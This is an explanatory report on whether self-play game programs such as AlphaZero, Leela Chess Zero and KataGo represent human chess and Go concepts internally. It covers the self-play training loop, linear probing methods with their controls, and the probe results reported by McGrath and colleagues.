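# Whether self-play systems rediscover human concepts in their internal representations

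## Self-play training and why it tests where concepts come from

In self-play training, a program learns a game by playing against itself, without data from human games. Such programs play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human. Each relies on a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of numbers, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts. Researchers have examined these networks to see whether they contain the concepts that human players use, such as king safety or passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

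It is not very surprising to find human concepts in a network that learned from humans. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists some examples from earlier research: single neurons in an image classifier that correspond to snow or mountain tops, and information about syntax inside language models. But people wrote the text and chose the classifier's categories, so these networks may hold human concepts only because their data were full of them. None of these networks exceeded human performance either, and a weak system may be easier to interpret just because it is simple.

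As McGrath and colleagues argue, AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, avoids both objections because it never learned from human games and plays at a superhuman level. Self-play therefore works like an experimental control, removing the human examples while keeping the game the same. If a human concept still appears in the network, it cannot have come from human data and most likely came from the game itself. McGrath and colleagues also expect that if human-understandable concepts exist in AlphaZero, they will probably exist in other strong networks too. This is less certain, because chess has fixed rules, one goal and no hidden information, and such a tidy domain may push learners towards particular concepts harder than most domains do.

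### The training loop

DeepMind moved to self-play in stages. The first published version of AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. One reason to start from human games was that, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found successful hand-written rules of thumb for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 international titles. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general form of the algorithm, AlphaZero,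 to chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings.

The loop runs as follows.

1. The network takes a position as input and produces a probability for every move (the policy) and a single number for the expected result (the value). Hence the name policy-value network.
2. A tree search explores possible continuations, with the network as its guide, and produces a new and usually better set of move probabilities.
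3. The program draws a move from the search's probabilities and plays it, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the policy comes closer to the search's probabilities, and the value closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The search in step 2 is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. During AlphaZero's training it ran 800 simulations for every move. A simulation starts at the current position and goes down a tree of continuations, and at each position it follows the move a with the highest total of

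Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times simulations have taken it, ΣN is the sum of these counts over all available moves, and c is a constant. The right-hand part is a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often, so in the long run the choice depends on Q(a). When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it, adds it to the tree, and updates the averages for the moves that led there. At the end, each move's search probability is its share of the visits. The program also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the tree, so that the search sometimes tries moves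 the network rates as unlikely.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to capturing a knight and 5% to a quiet retreat. The search explores the capture first, but that line loses the queen three moves later, which lowers the capture's average value. The search then shifts to the retreat, which ends up with most of the visits. Training moves the network's probabilities toward each move's share of the visits, so in similar positions the network gives the retreat a higher probability before any search begins.

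In symbols, the network computes (p, v) = f(s) from a position s, and training lowers the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game and π the vector of search probabilities. The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The term with the logarithm penalises a policy that differs from the search. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing large (its constant c is a different one from the c in the search).

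This works because looking ahead makes the program stronger than its network alone. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement operator, meaning that it usually turns a policy into a better one. The network always has a stronger player to imitate, which is the network itself with 800 simulations added. Information about the game enters training only through the rules, which determine the legal moves and the result.

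AlphaZero trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that in the final evaluation it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. At that time, Stockfish judged positions by features that strong players and programmers had written by hand. It examined about 60 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined about 60,000. Because AlphaZero examines so many fewer positions, it has to get much of its strength from its network's judgement of them, so the network is a sensible place to look for chess knowledge.

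People still supply the rules of the game, the encoding of the board and the architecture of the network.

### Inside the network

A layer is one stage of the network's computation, and its activations are the numbers it produces for a given position. Together, these numbers form the network's internal representation of the position at that stage.

The chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied receives a stack of 8 by 8 grids. Twelve mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns currently stand. Others show the seven preceding positions, castling rights, repetitions, the side to move and two move counters. No grid marks a pinned knight or an exposed king, so if either can be read from the activations, the network's computation made it explicit.

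The input then passes through 20 residual blocks, each of which McGrath and colleagues count as a layer. A residual block takes the previous block's activations, adds a correction computed from them, and sets any negative totals to zero. The correction comes from 3 by 3 filters that combine the numbers at each square with those at its neighbours, so information about a rook on the far side of the board takes several layers to reach a square. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in total. After the last block, the network splits into a policy head, which turns the final activations into move probabilities, and a value head, which turns them into the expected result.

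Because each block starts from a copy of the previous block's output, information can persist from layer to layer while the network adds to it. Researchers can therefore test at what depth a concept appears. They can also test when it appears during training, because McGrath and colleagues saved the parameters every 1,000 steps of their million-step training run. They mainly used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict a chosen concept.

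### The programs, their ratings and the rules of Go

Besides AlphaZero, two other self-play programs matter here. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes it as still competing at the highest level of computer chess. KataGo is a Go program by David Wu, who published its code and trained networks so anyone can examine them. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports training it from random play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, over 4.2 million games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

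The Elo rating is the usual measure of strength for both people and programs. It places players on a single scale based on their results against one another. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. Ratings in Go cannot be compared with ratings in chess.

AlphaGo Zero is much weaker without its search. Silver and colleagues rated a large version, after 40 days of training, at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when the network alone played the move it gave the highest probability. The network alone is still a very good Go player, rated just below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui (3,144). But by the standard Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for gaps that large. McGrath and colleagues attribute superhuman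 play to the network and search together, yet their probes read only the network. The claim that strong systems can be legible is therefore somewhat weaker than "superhuman" suggests. The claim about human data is unaffected, because neither the network nor the search uses any.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and the player who moved second receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points. In a ladder, a tactic that comes up later in this report, one player threatens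 capture move after move. Each escape gives the threatened group a second liberty, and the attacker's next stone reduces it to one again.

Under these rules, KataGo is a less clean control than AlphaZero. AlphaZero's input for Go consists of the stones, a short history of the game and the colour to move. Wu gave KataGo additional inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder can capture, and areas that are safe whatever the opponent does. He also trained it to predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point. KataGo can learn without the extra inputs. When Wu removed them in a shorter test run, along with two small shortcuts for the end of the game, training to a given strength took roughly 1.55 times as long. Still, if a researcher finds liberties or ladders in the ordinary KataGo network, those concepts come at least partly from the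 inputs Wu supplied.

### Three possible answers

The games provide some, but mixed, evidence that self-play systems rediscover human concepts. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings in an online database and played each one frequently during training. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), also lists king safety and pawn structure among the human themes in the system's play. It quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu on moves that go against shogi theory, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board. In shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most common human openings but hardly ever the other. In Go, AlphaGo Zero found standard human corner sequences and later moved on to previously unknown variations. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn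 about them very early.

Moves are indirect evidence about concepts, though. Two players may choose the same opening for different reasons, and a strange move may come from familiar ideas combined with deeper calculation. To find out what a network represents, researchers have to look at its activations, and broadly they could find any of three things.

The network's concepts could be the same as the human ones. We would expect this if the game itself favours certain summaries, so that every capable learner arrives at them however it was taught. In the wider debate, such summaries are called natural abstractions.

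The concepts that humans and machines represent could partly overlap. Schut and colleagues draw them as two intersecting sets. Some concepts lie in both sets, some belong only to humans, and some are machine-unique, meaning that the network encodes them but human experts do not have them. On this view, the interesting work is measuring how large each region is.

Alternatively, the network's concepts could barely overlap with human ones, and terms like "king safety" would then be labels that people apply to a computation organised differently. McGrath and colleagues point out that if the representations of strong networks bear no resemblance to human concepts, people will have a limited ability to understand any faithful explanation of their decisions.

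## What it means for a network to have a human concept

To choose between these answers, researchers need to define "concept" and say what would count as finding one in a network. The two groups that have looked for concepts in AlphaZero define the word differently.

### Two definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. Any function qualifies as long as a person specifies it in advance. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or a continuous score, such as mobility, which measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. McGrath and colleagues took many of their functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent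 in its evaluation matches, and wrote another 116 themselves.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". Knowledge here means information that helps someone solve a task, and a unit leaves out everything irrelevant. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to identify beaks in birds. They test for transfer, counting something as a concept if examples of it help another player or program solve new problems of the same kind.

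The two definitions differ on a function that returns 1 if the number of pieces on light squares is even and 0 if it is odd. McGrath and colleagues' definition would count it as a concept because it is a function of the position. But it is hard to see how learning it could help anyone play better, so it fails the test that Schut and colleagues set.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. In one position that Schut and colleagues discuss, White is attacking the black king, and most players would continue with a rook capture on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away to regroup its pieces on the opposite side. Schut and colleagues treat the idea behind this plan as a concept and look for it in a sequence of positions rather than a single one. Nobody had written a function that detects this concept. One may exist in principle, but until someone writes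 it, researchers have no labels to fit a probe to.

The functions McGrath and colleagues use are human concepts only because people chose them. Schut and colleagues' definition does not require that anyone already has the concept, so it allows for concepts that only machines have.

### Four claims of rising strength

One human concept in chess is queen capture, which means that the side to move can take the opponent's queen. Saying that a network "has" this concept could mean at least four things.

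In the weakest sense, a network has a concept if its input contains the information needed to determine whether the concept applies. The board and the rules determine whether a player can take the queen, so every chess network meets this standard, even one with random parameters, and so does a sheet of paper with the position written on it.

Whether a queen can be captured is decodable from a layer if a probe fitted to the layer's activations on some positions can predict it on others. McGrath and colleagues found this in AlphaZero, with accuracy rising over the early layers. They expect a gradual rise because the network's filters are local, so a capture from the next square becomes decodable before a bishop's capture from across the board.

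To say that the network uses the concept is a further claim. If it does, erasing the encoding of queen capture from the activations should make the network start to overlook free queens. A probe cannot establish that the network uses a concept, because later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer carries. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, that a probe score shows whether a concept is encoded but not how. It addresses this by tracing which features inside the network produce the encoding. According to one mathematical argument, a researcher can change whatever a linear probe can measure by adding a vector to the activations. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the argument covers only the last layer of a language model, so it gives no guarantee for intermediate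 layers.

The strongest claim is that the concept plays the same role in the network as it does in human thought. A player who sees that she can take the queen can give this as the reason for her move, check whether it is a trap, and explain it to a beginner. A network might only predict a better result whenever a queen capture is available. McGrath and colleagues say that whether a network's representation matches a person's mental model is an open problem, and that their probes measure only correlation.

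Researchers sometimes conflate a concept being decodable from a model's activations with the model understanding it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, start from the principle that if a model truly understands a concept, some direction in its activations should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Even if this is right, finding such a direction shows that the concept is decodable but isn't enough to show that the model understands it.

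### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

For a layer with activations z, the prediction of a linear probe is

w · z + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept such as queen capture, the probe passes this sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A result above one half counts as yes.

To fit the probe, a researcher chooses the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible over N positions (McGrath and colleagues add a similar penalty on b):

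(1/N) Σ (prediction − c)² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first part is the average squared error, where c is the true value of the concept. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and λ sets the penalty's strength. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero and the probe uses only a few of the layer's activations. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

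McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For continuous concepts, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions, used another 30,000 to choose λ, and tested it on 30,000 more. They repeated this for every concept and layer, at many points in AlphaZero's training.

They score a continuous concept with r², the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − average of c)².

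A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. Suppose that four positions have mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2. The average mobility score is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. So r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9.

The score for a yes-or-no concept is twice the probe's accuracy minus one. If a probe is right about queen capture in 900 of 1,000 positions, its accuracy is 0.9 and its score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If it is right in only 500, the average result of random guessing, it scores 0. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without each yes-or-no concept, so a probe can't score well by always giving the same answer. If players could take the queen in only 5% of positions, a probe that always answered no would be 95% accurate and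 score 0.9 without using the network's activations.

No r² threshold determines whether a concept is present. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and they trust sharp rises in r² between layers or training checkpoints more than any single score.

### Why no layer can add information

There is an apparent paradox in using probes this way. The input completely determines the activations at every layer, so no layer can contain information about a concept that the input lacks. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

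I(c; z_d) ≤ I(c; z₀).

Here I(c; z) is the mutual information between the concept c and z, or how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about c. The input is z₀, and the activations at layer d are z_d. A layer can lose information about c but cannot add any. Some researchers have concluded from this that probing is not meaningful, as *Conditional probing* (2021) recounts.

*Conditional probing* replies that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. A layer can make information easier to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. By the standard measure, the encrypted text and the plain text carry the same information, but a reader can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore adds usable information, which depends on what the reader can compute.

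Queen capture is a good example of information that a linear probe cannot use in its raw form. Take four positions that differ only in where White's rook and Black's queen stand. The rook is on a1 or b1 and the queen on a8 or b8, with nothing between the two ranks and White to move. White can take the queen if both pieces are on the a-file or both are on the b-file, and not otherwise. A linear probe on the raw input has one fixed weight for each piece on each square, so to get all four positions right it would need

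- R(a1) + Q(a8) and R(b1) + Q(b8) above some threshold, and
- R(a1) + Q(b8) and R(b1) + Q(a8) below it.

But each line contains all four weights exactly once, so the two lines have the same total. The conditions therefore cannot both hold, and the probe must get at least one position wrong. If some layer of the network has an activation that is positive whenever White attacks the queen, the same kind of probe needs only that activation.

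The r² score measures this sort of gain. McGrath and colleagues note that for an observer limited to linear functions, usable information is proportional to the r² of the best such function. So if r² rises from one layer to the next, the network has made more of the concept accessible to a linear function.

### Three controls

A high score is informative only in comparison with what a probe would achieve anyway, and McGrath and colleagues make three comparisons.

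Researchers first fit a probe to the raw input. If it scores as well as a probe on layer 10, the layer-10 score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. For example, the number of pawns each side has is easy to read from the input grids. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this comparison part of their definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They say a network has learned a model of some part of the world only if no equally simple function of the raw data yields the same model. They warn that raw data often yield such a model in unexpected ways. Counts of which words appear together, for instance, already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so we may learn little about a language model by finding that map inside it.

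The next control is an untrained network with random parameters. It turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and these random combinations of the input can make some concepts easier to read by chance. A concept therefore has to be easier to read from the trained network than from this one.

Finally, McGrath and colleagues trained the probe to predict random numbers. A probe with thousands of weights might memorise its examples, and high accuracy would then reflect the probe's capacity rather than anything in the network. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a standing concern about the method, since accuracy alone cannot distinguish real encoding from memorisation. The probe scored zero on the random targets at every layer of AlphaZero and every stage of training, so memorisation does not explain these results.

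### Confounders, nonlinear encodings and the pinned queen

A probe can pass all three controls and still have found the wrong concept. Suppose a layer encodes whether an enemy piece attacks the queen, but not whether that piece can legally capture it. The two nearly always agree. They differ when the only attacker is a knight that cannot leave its square without exposing its own king to check. If 20 of 1,000 test positions are of this kind, a probe that reads only the attack will be right in the other 980 and score 0.96. Testing on new positions from the same source does not help, because the two will agree just as often there. A researcher would have to collect positions in which the queen is attacked but cannot legally be captured, and check which of the two the probe's output matches.

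The opposite error is to miss a concept that is present. The best-known case involves a network trained on records of Othello games rather than by self-play. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the first linear probes for the state of its board had high error rates, while small nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a complicated form. Other researchers then probed for whose stone was on a square instead of its colour. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine two such facts, for the same reason that it fails with the rook and the queen. AlphaZero's input is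 always oriented towards the side to move, so researchers who describe chess concepts in the same way are less likely to run into this problem.

No such rewording works for some encodings. Lee and colleagues give the example of language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. They conclude that a claim about linear encoding is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of data.

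A more powerful probe might detect concepts that a simple one misses, but a sufficiently powerful probe could work out queen capture from the raw board, and its success would then not be evidence about the network. McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason, but a simple probe can understate what a network encodes. They imagine a network that marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. A probe would need a separate weight for each of the 64 squares. The L1 penalty may remove the weights for squares where players rarely lose their queens, and the score would fall below 1 even though the network had encoded the concept perfectly.

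A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the concept may be absent, nonlinear, or spread over too many activations. For a concept such as Stockfish's "threats", which sums different threats weighted by how serious its programmers thought they were, the network may also encode each threat but weight them differently. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias in language models, partly addresses this problem. It supplements control tasks, which test whether a positive finding is trustworthy, with a statistical detectability threshold that determines when a failure to find something is meaningful.

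Scientists usually deal with confounders by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but chess often makes this impossible. Suppose White has a rook on e1 and Black has a queen on e7 and a king on e8, with nothing else on the file and White to move. White can take the queen, which is in an absolute pin, meaning that it cannot leave the file without exposing its king to check. To remove the possibility of capturing the queen, a researcher could move it to d7, but the rook would then attack the king, which is illegal when it is White's turn. Removing the rook changes the material, and placing a pawn between the rook and the queen changes the pawn structure. McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to argue that many chess concepts are entangled, so no pair of positions differs in only one of them.

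Researchers can alter the activations that encode queen capture without changing the board. This tests whether the network uses the encoding, but the altered activations may be unlike those of any real position, and the network's output may then make no sense.

### The yardstick objection

McGrath and colleagues took their test positions from human games and many of their labels from hand-written code. This method can only find concepts that people have already named. If AlphaZero organised most of its computation around ideas that no human has, the probes would still detect the human concepts and miss the rest. Schut and colleagues describe the same bias in how people study AlphaZero's games, where they interpret the machine's knowledge in terms of their own.

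The standard for comparison is also narrower than "human concepts" suggests. As McGrath and colleagues concede, Stockfish's evaluation differs from any grandmaster's, and another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have supplied different labels. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela Chess Zero, again takes its concepts from Stockfish 8, but it examines how the moves favoured at each layer would raise or lower a concept's value, rather than whether a probe can read the concept from the activations.

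The human positions matter as well as the human labels, because a confounder may track a concept closely in the positions people reach but not in those that only AlphaZero reaches. A cautionary example from language research, cited by Lee and colleagues, is GloVe, a set of word representations that solved 75% of analogy problems on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

The objection can be partly answered, and it does not undermine the positive findings of McGrath and colleagues. Whether a self-play network contains human concepts is a question about human concepts, so it is right to test the network against them. AlphaZero was not trained on the labels. McGrath and colleagues also use the same positions, labels and fitting procedure throughout, so a score that rises between two checkpoints must reflect a change in the network.

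Probe results for human concepts don't show how human a network is overall. A hundred decodable human concepts could make up most of what the network represents or only a small part of it, and the probe scores would be the same. To find out which, researchers need methods that start without labels, and even these still involve human language. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept in words will resemble existing concepts, because the words already express those concepts.

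## Human chess concepts found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to search AlphaZero for many human chess concepts. They published the results in a long preprint in 2021 and a shorter journal article in 2022. They also compared AlphaZero's openings with five centuries of human games. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world chess champion, described how AlphaZero's play changed during training.

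### What they probed for

Stockfish 8 evaluates a position by adding up scores for different aspects of it. Material is the value of each side's pieces, and imbalance corrects for how well particular combinations of pieces work together. Mobility, king safety, threats and space (roughly, how much room a side has behind its own pawns) have separate scores. A total of 0.25 means a slight advantage for White and −1.48 a big advantage for Black, as the chess journalist Peter Doggers explains in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*.

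McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for the total evaluation score from an old version of Stockfish and for the components of that score. They chose this version so that they could relate their findings to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's play by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. They also wrote 116 concepts themselves. These are mostly narrower and include whether the side to move is in check, whether one of its pawns is pinned to its king, whether it faces checkmate on the next move, and many details of pawn structure.

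McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their 100,000 human games before sampling, so that no probe's score could be inflated by positions appearing in both the training and test sets. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare in human play. After balancing positions with and without each concept, they had only 50,363 training positions for the rarest one, compared with up to 100,000 for the others.

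Each probe covers one concept at one layer and one point in training. There are 21 layers to probe, counting the raw input as layer 0, so the 116 custom concepts alone need 2,436 probes for every saved version of the network.

The researchers plot the probe's score for each concept as the height of a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot. One horizontal axis is training time, up to 1 million steps, and the other is depth, from the raw input to block 20. Two edges of the surface are controls. The edge at depth 0 gives the probe's score on the raw input, and the edge at step 0 gives its score on the untrained network.

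Suppose a plot has a height of 0.1 along both of these edges. At 100,000 steps, it climbs from 0.1 at the input to 0.7 at block 8, then stays level up to block 20. This would mean that by 100,000 steps the network has learned to compute the concept, or something closely correlated with it, in its first eight blocks, and that the later blocks neither sharpen nor erase the encoding.

### A shared rise near 32,000 steps

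In many of the plots, the score stays low at every depth until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. After that, it rises steeply with depth over the early blocks and usually levels off by block 10.

Stockfish's total score is one of the concepts that become decodable this way. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 for it after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onwards.

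Decoding Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations is weaker evidence of human concepts than decoding narrower concepts. The total score estimates who is winning, and AlphaZero's value head learns to estimate the same thing. Two accurate estimates will agree on most positions, whatever concepts produce them. AlphaZero's training targets don't include, for example, whether the side to move is in check or can capture a queen, yet both become decodable.

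McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau after block 10. The later blocks may be choosing a move, or they may be computing features that are not on the list of human concepts. Plateaus are also likely in any residual network, because a concept can remain decodable up to block 20 even if no block after block 10 uses it.

A different network provides some evidence for the first explanation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines which moves a Leela Chess Zero network favours at each layer. Across layers 6 to 10, the effect of the favoured moves on most concepts stays fairly constant. In the late layers, the network increasingly favours moves that make its own king safer and reduce the opponent's threats, and it gives less weight to attack. Its playing ability improves sharply over the same layers. So late layers can contribute a lot to move selection, although this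 doesn't rule out that they also compute something unfamiliar.

A mate threat is present if the opponent could checkmate the side to move in one move. The probe's accuracy for this concept keeps rising throughout the network. Mate threats are harder to detect than checks because the network has to combine the attacking pieces, the squares the king could escape to, and the defenders that could block or capture. McGrath and colleagues interpret the rise in accuracy as a sign that later blocks process threats further and represent some consequences of the opponent's possible moves. Testing whether the network looks ahead would take experiments that alter its activations.

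### Scores that fade

Stockfish's threats score at first becomes easier to decode from AlphaZero's internal representations as it trains, then harder as AlphaZero gets stronger. A probe can predict imbalance from early blocks but not from block 20. McGrath and colleagues report that Stockfish's material score also becomes less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps.

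One explanation is that AlphaZero's judgement came close to Stockfish's and then moved away as it continued to improve. Stockfish 8 computes its threats score with a fixed formula, which will misjudge some positions. A network may therefore improve by moving towards the formula at first and away from it once it is stronger. Doggers notes that Sadler and Regan had already concluded from AlphaZero's games that it treats material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. The probes show a similar difference inside the network.

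Another explanation is that early blocks compute the concept as an intermediate result and later blocks overwrite it once they have used it. This could explain why the score falls with depth, but it explains less well why the score falls late in training. The network may also still encode the concept, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer read.

The fading scores show that a concept can be decodable at one stage and much less so at another. A researcher who had probed only the last block of the finished network would have concluded that AlphaZero has no representation of imbalance, although probing an early block would have led to the opposite conclusion.

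In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that the probes did poorly on many pawn concepts. This is surprising, because human players consider pawn structure one of the foundations of strategy, and DeepMind had seen it in AlphaZero's play. AlphaZero may still represent pawn structure despite the low scores. The network could mark a pawn pattern only on the squares where it occurs, and a sparse linear probe might miss this, as it might miss a capturable queen. But the low scores are not evidence that it does, so the finding of "many human concepts" comes disproportionately from concepts about material, attacks and the king.

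### Twelve positions with a queen to take

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues probed the fully trained network for Stockfish's total score at block 10, where the probe was most accurate, and selected the largest 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange.

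A queen trade shows why this might happen. When Black's queen has just captured White's and White can recapture, Black is a queen ahead. An evaluation based on the pieces currently on the board therefore gives Black an enormous advantage, but the game may be level after the recapture.

Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to judge such positions accurately, because Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way and evaluates the position only after the exchange ends. AlphaZero's search has no special rule for exchanges, so a simulation may stop halfway through one, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network therefore learned to take the coming recapture into account.

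The direction of the errors supports this explanation. The researchers fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's score, including its mistakes in the middle of exchanges. If the activations had simply encoded the pieces on the board, the probe should have been able to reproduce these mistakes. Instead, its predictions leaned towards what the score would be after the recapture. The explanation is only a hypothesis based on a dozen extreme cases, and the researchers present it as one.

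It also shows that an imperfect score can mean either that the network captures the human concept poorly or that it captures the concept better than the code that produced the labels.

### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation

A decodable concept may have nothing to do with how the network judges a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts. This reverses the direction of the probes, which predict human concepts from activations. They calculated the value of each concept directly from the board and fitted

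v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

to the output of the value head on 100,000 positions. Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concepts, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, where the value head's outputs lie. They repeated the fit at different points in training to see how the weights changed.

In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the weight for a pawn is 0.2, the weight for a rook is 1, and b is 0. The formula then predicts an evaluation of tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, for a player one pawn ahead, and tanh(1), or about 0.76, for a player one rook ahead. The rook's weight is five times the pawn's, so a rook is worth five pawns.

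Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. McGrath and colleagues obtained piece weights from AlphaZero, and after 128,000 training steps these had converged to values close to the standard ones. Nobody gave AlphaZero any piece values, so this is one of the study's clearest cases of a system learning a human concept from the game itself. It is also one of the easiest concepts to learn this way, because piece values summarise how much each piece tends to contribute to winning, and AlphaZero trains on millions of games with known results.

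The more ambitious version uses six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between positions, to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and did not increase substantially until 32,000, when the probe scores for these concepts also rose sharply. According to ChessBase, the company whose database supplied the human games, material later lost some of its importance as the subtler concepts gained.

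The two versions of the paper differ on the early part of this sequence. In the preprint, the first significant weights appear at 16,000 steps, and space is a late concept. Space's position in the order is therefore uncertain, but material comes before king safety and mobility in both versions.

Imbalance gained a small weight at 32,000 steps and quickly fell back to about zero. This fits the probe results, in which imbalance could be decoded from early blocks but not from the last one, which feeds the value head. Both methods suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation does not directly use Stockfish's notion of imbalance.

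A positive weight for king safety shows that AlphaZero's evaluation tends to be higher when Stockfish scores the king as safer and the other five scores are equal. The formula's weights do not show how the network computes its evaluation. Positions with a safe king may also have other good features that the formula leaves out, and the weight for king safety would then partly reflect those.

### Why material comes first

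Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, found that concepts emerged in a similar order on much smaller boards. They trained one self-play program on a 4-by-5 board for 25,000 games and another on a 6-by-6 board for 200,000, then probed both for four concepts. The program on the 4-by-5 board first developed a representation of having more material than its opponent, then of being able to capture the opponent's queen, and then of the possibility of checkmate.

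The researchers' explanation is that early in training, both sides play almost randomly and win mainly by accident. The player with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. Material is therefore a simple predictor of the winner even when neither player has any skill. King safety is harder to learn from such games because an exposed king matters much less if the opponent doesn't know how to attack it.

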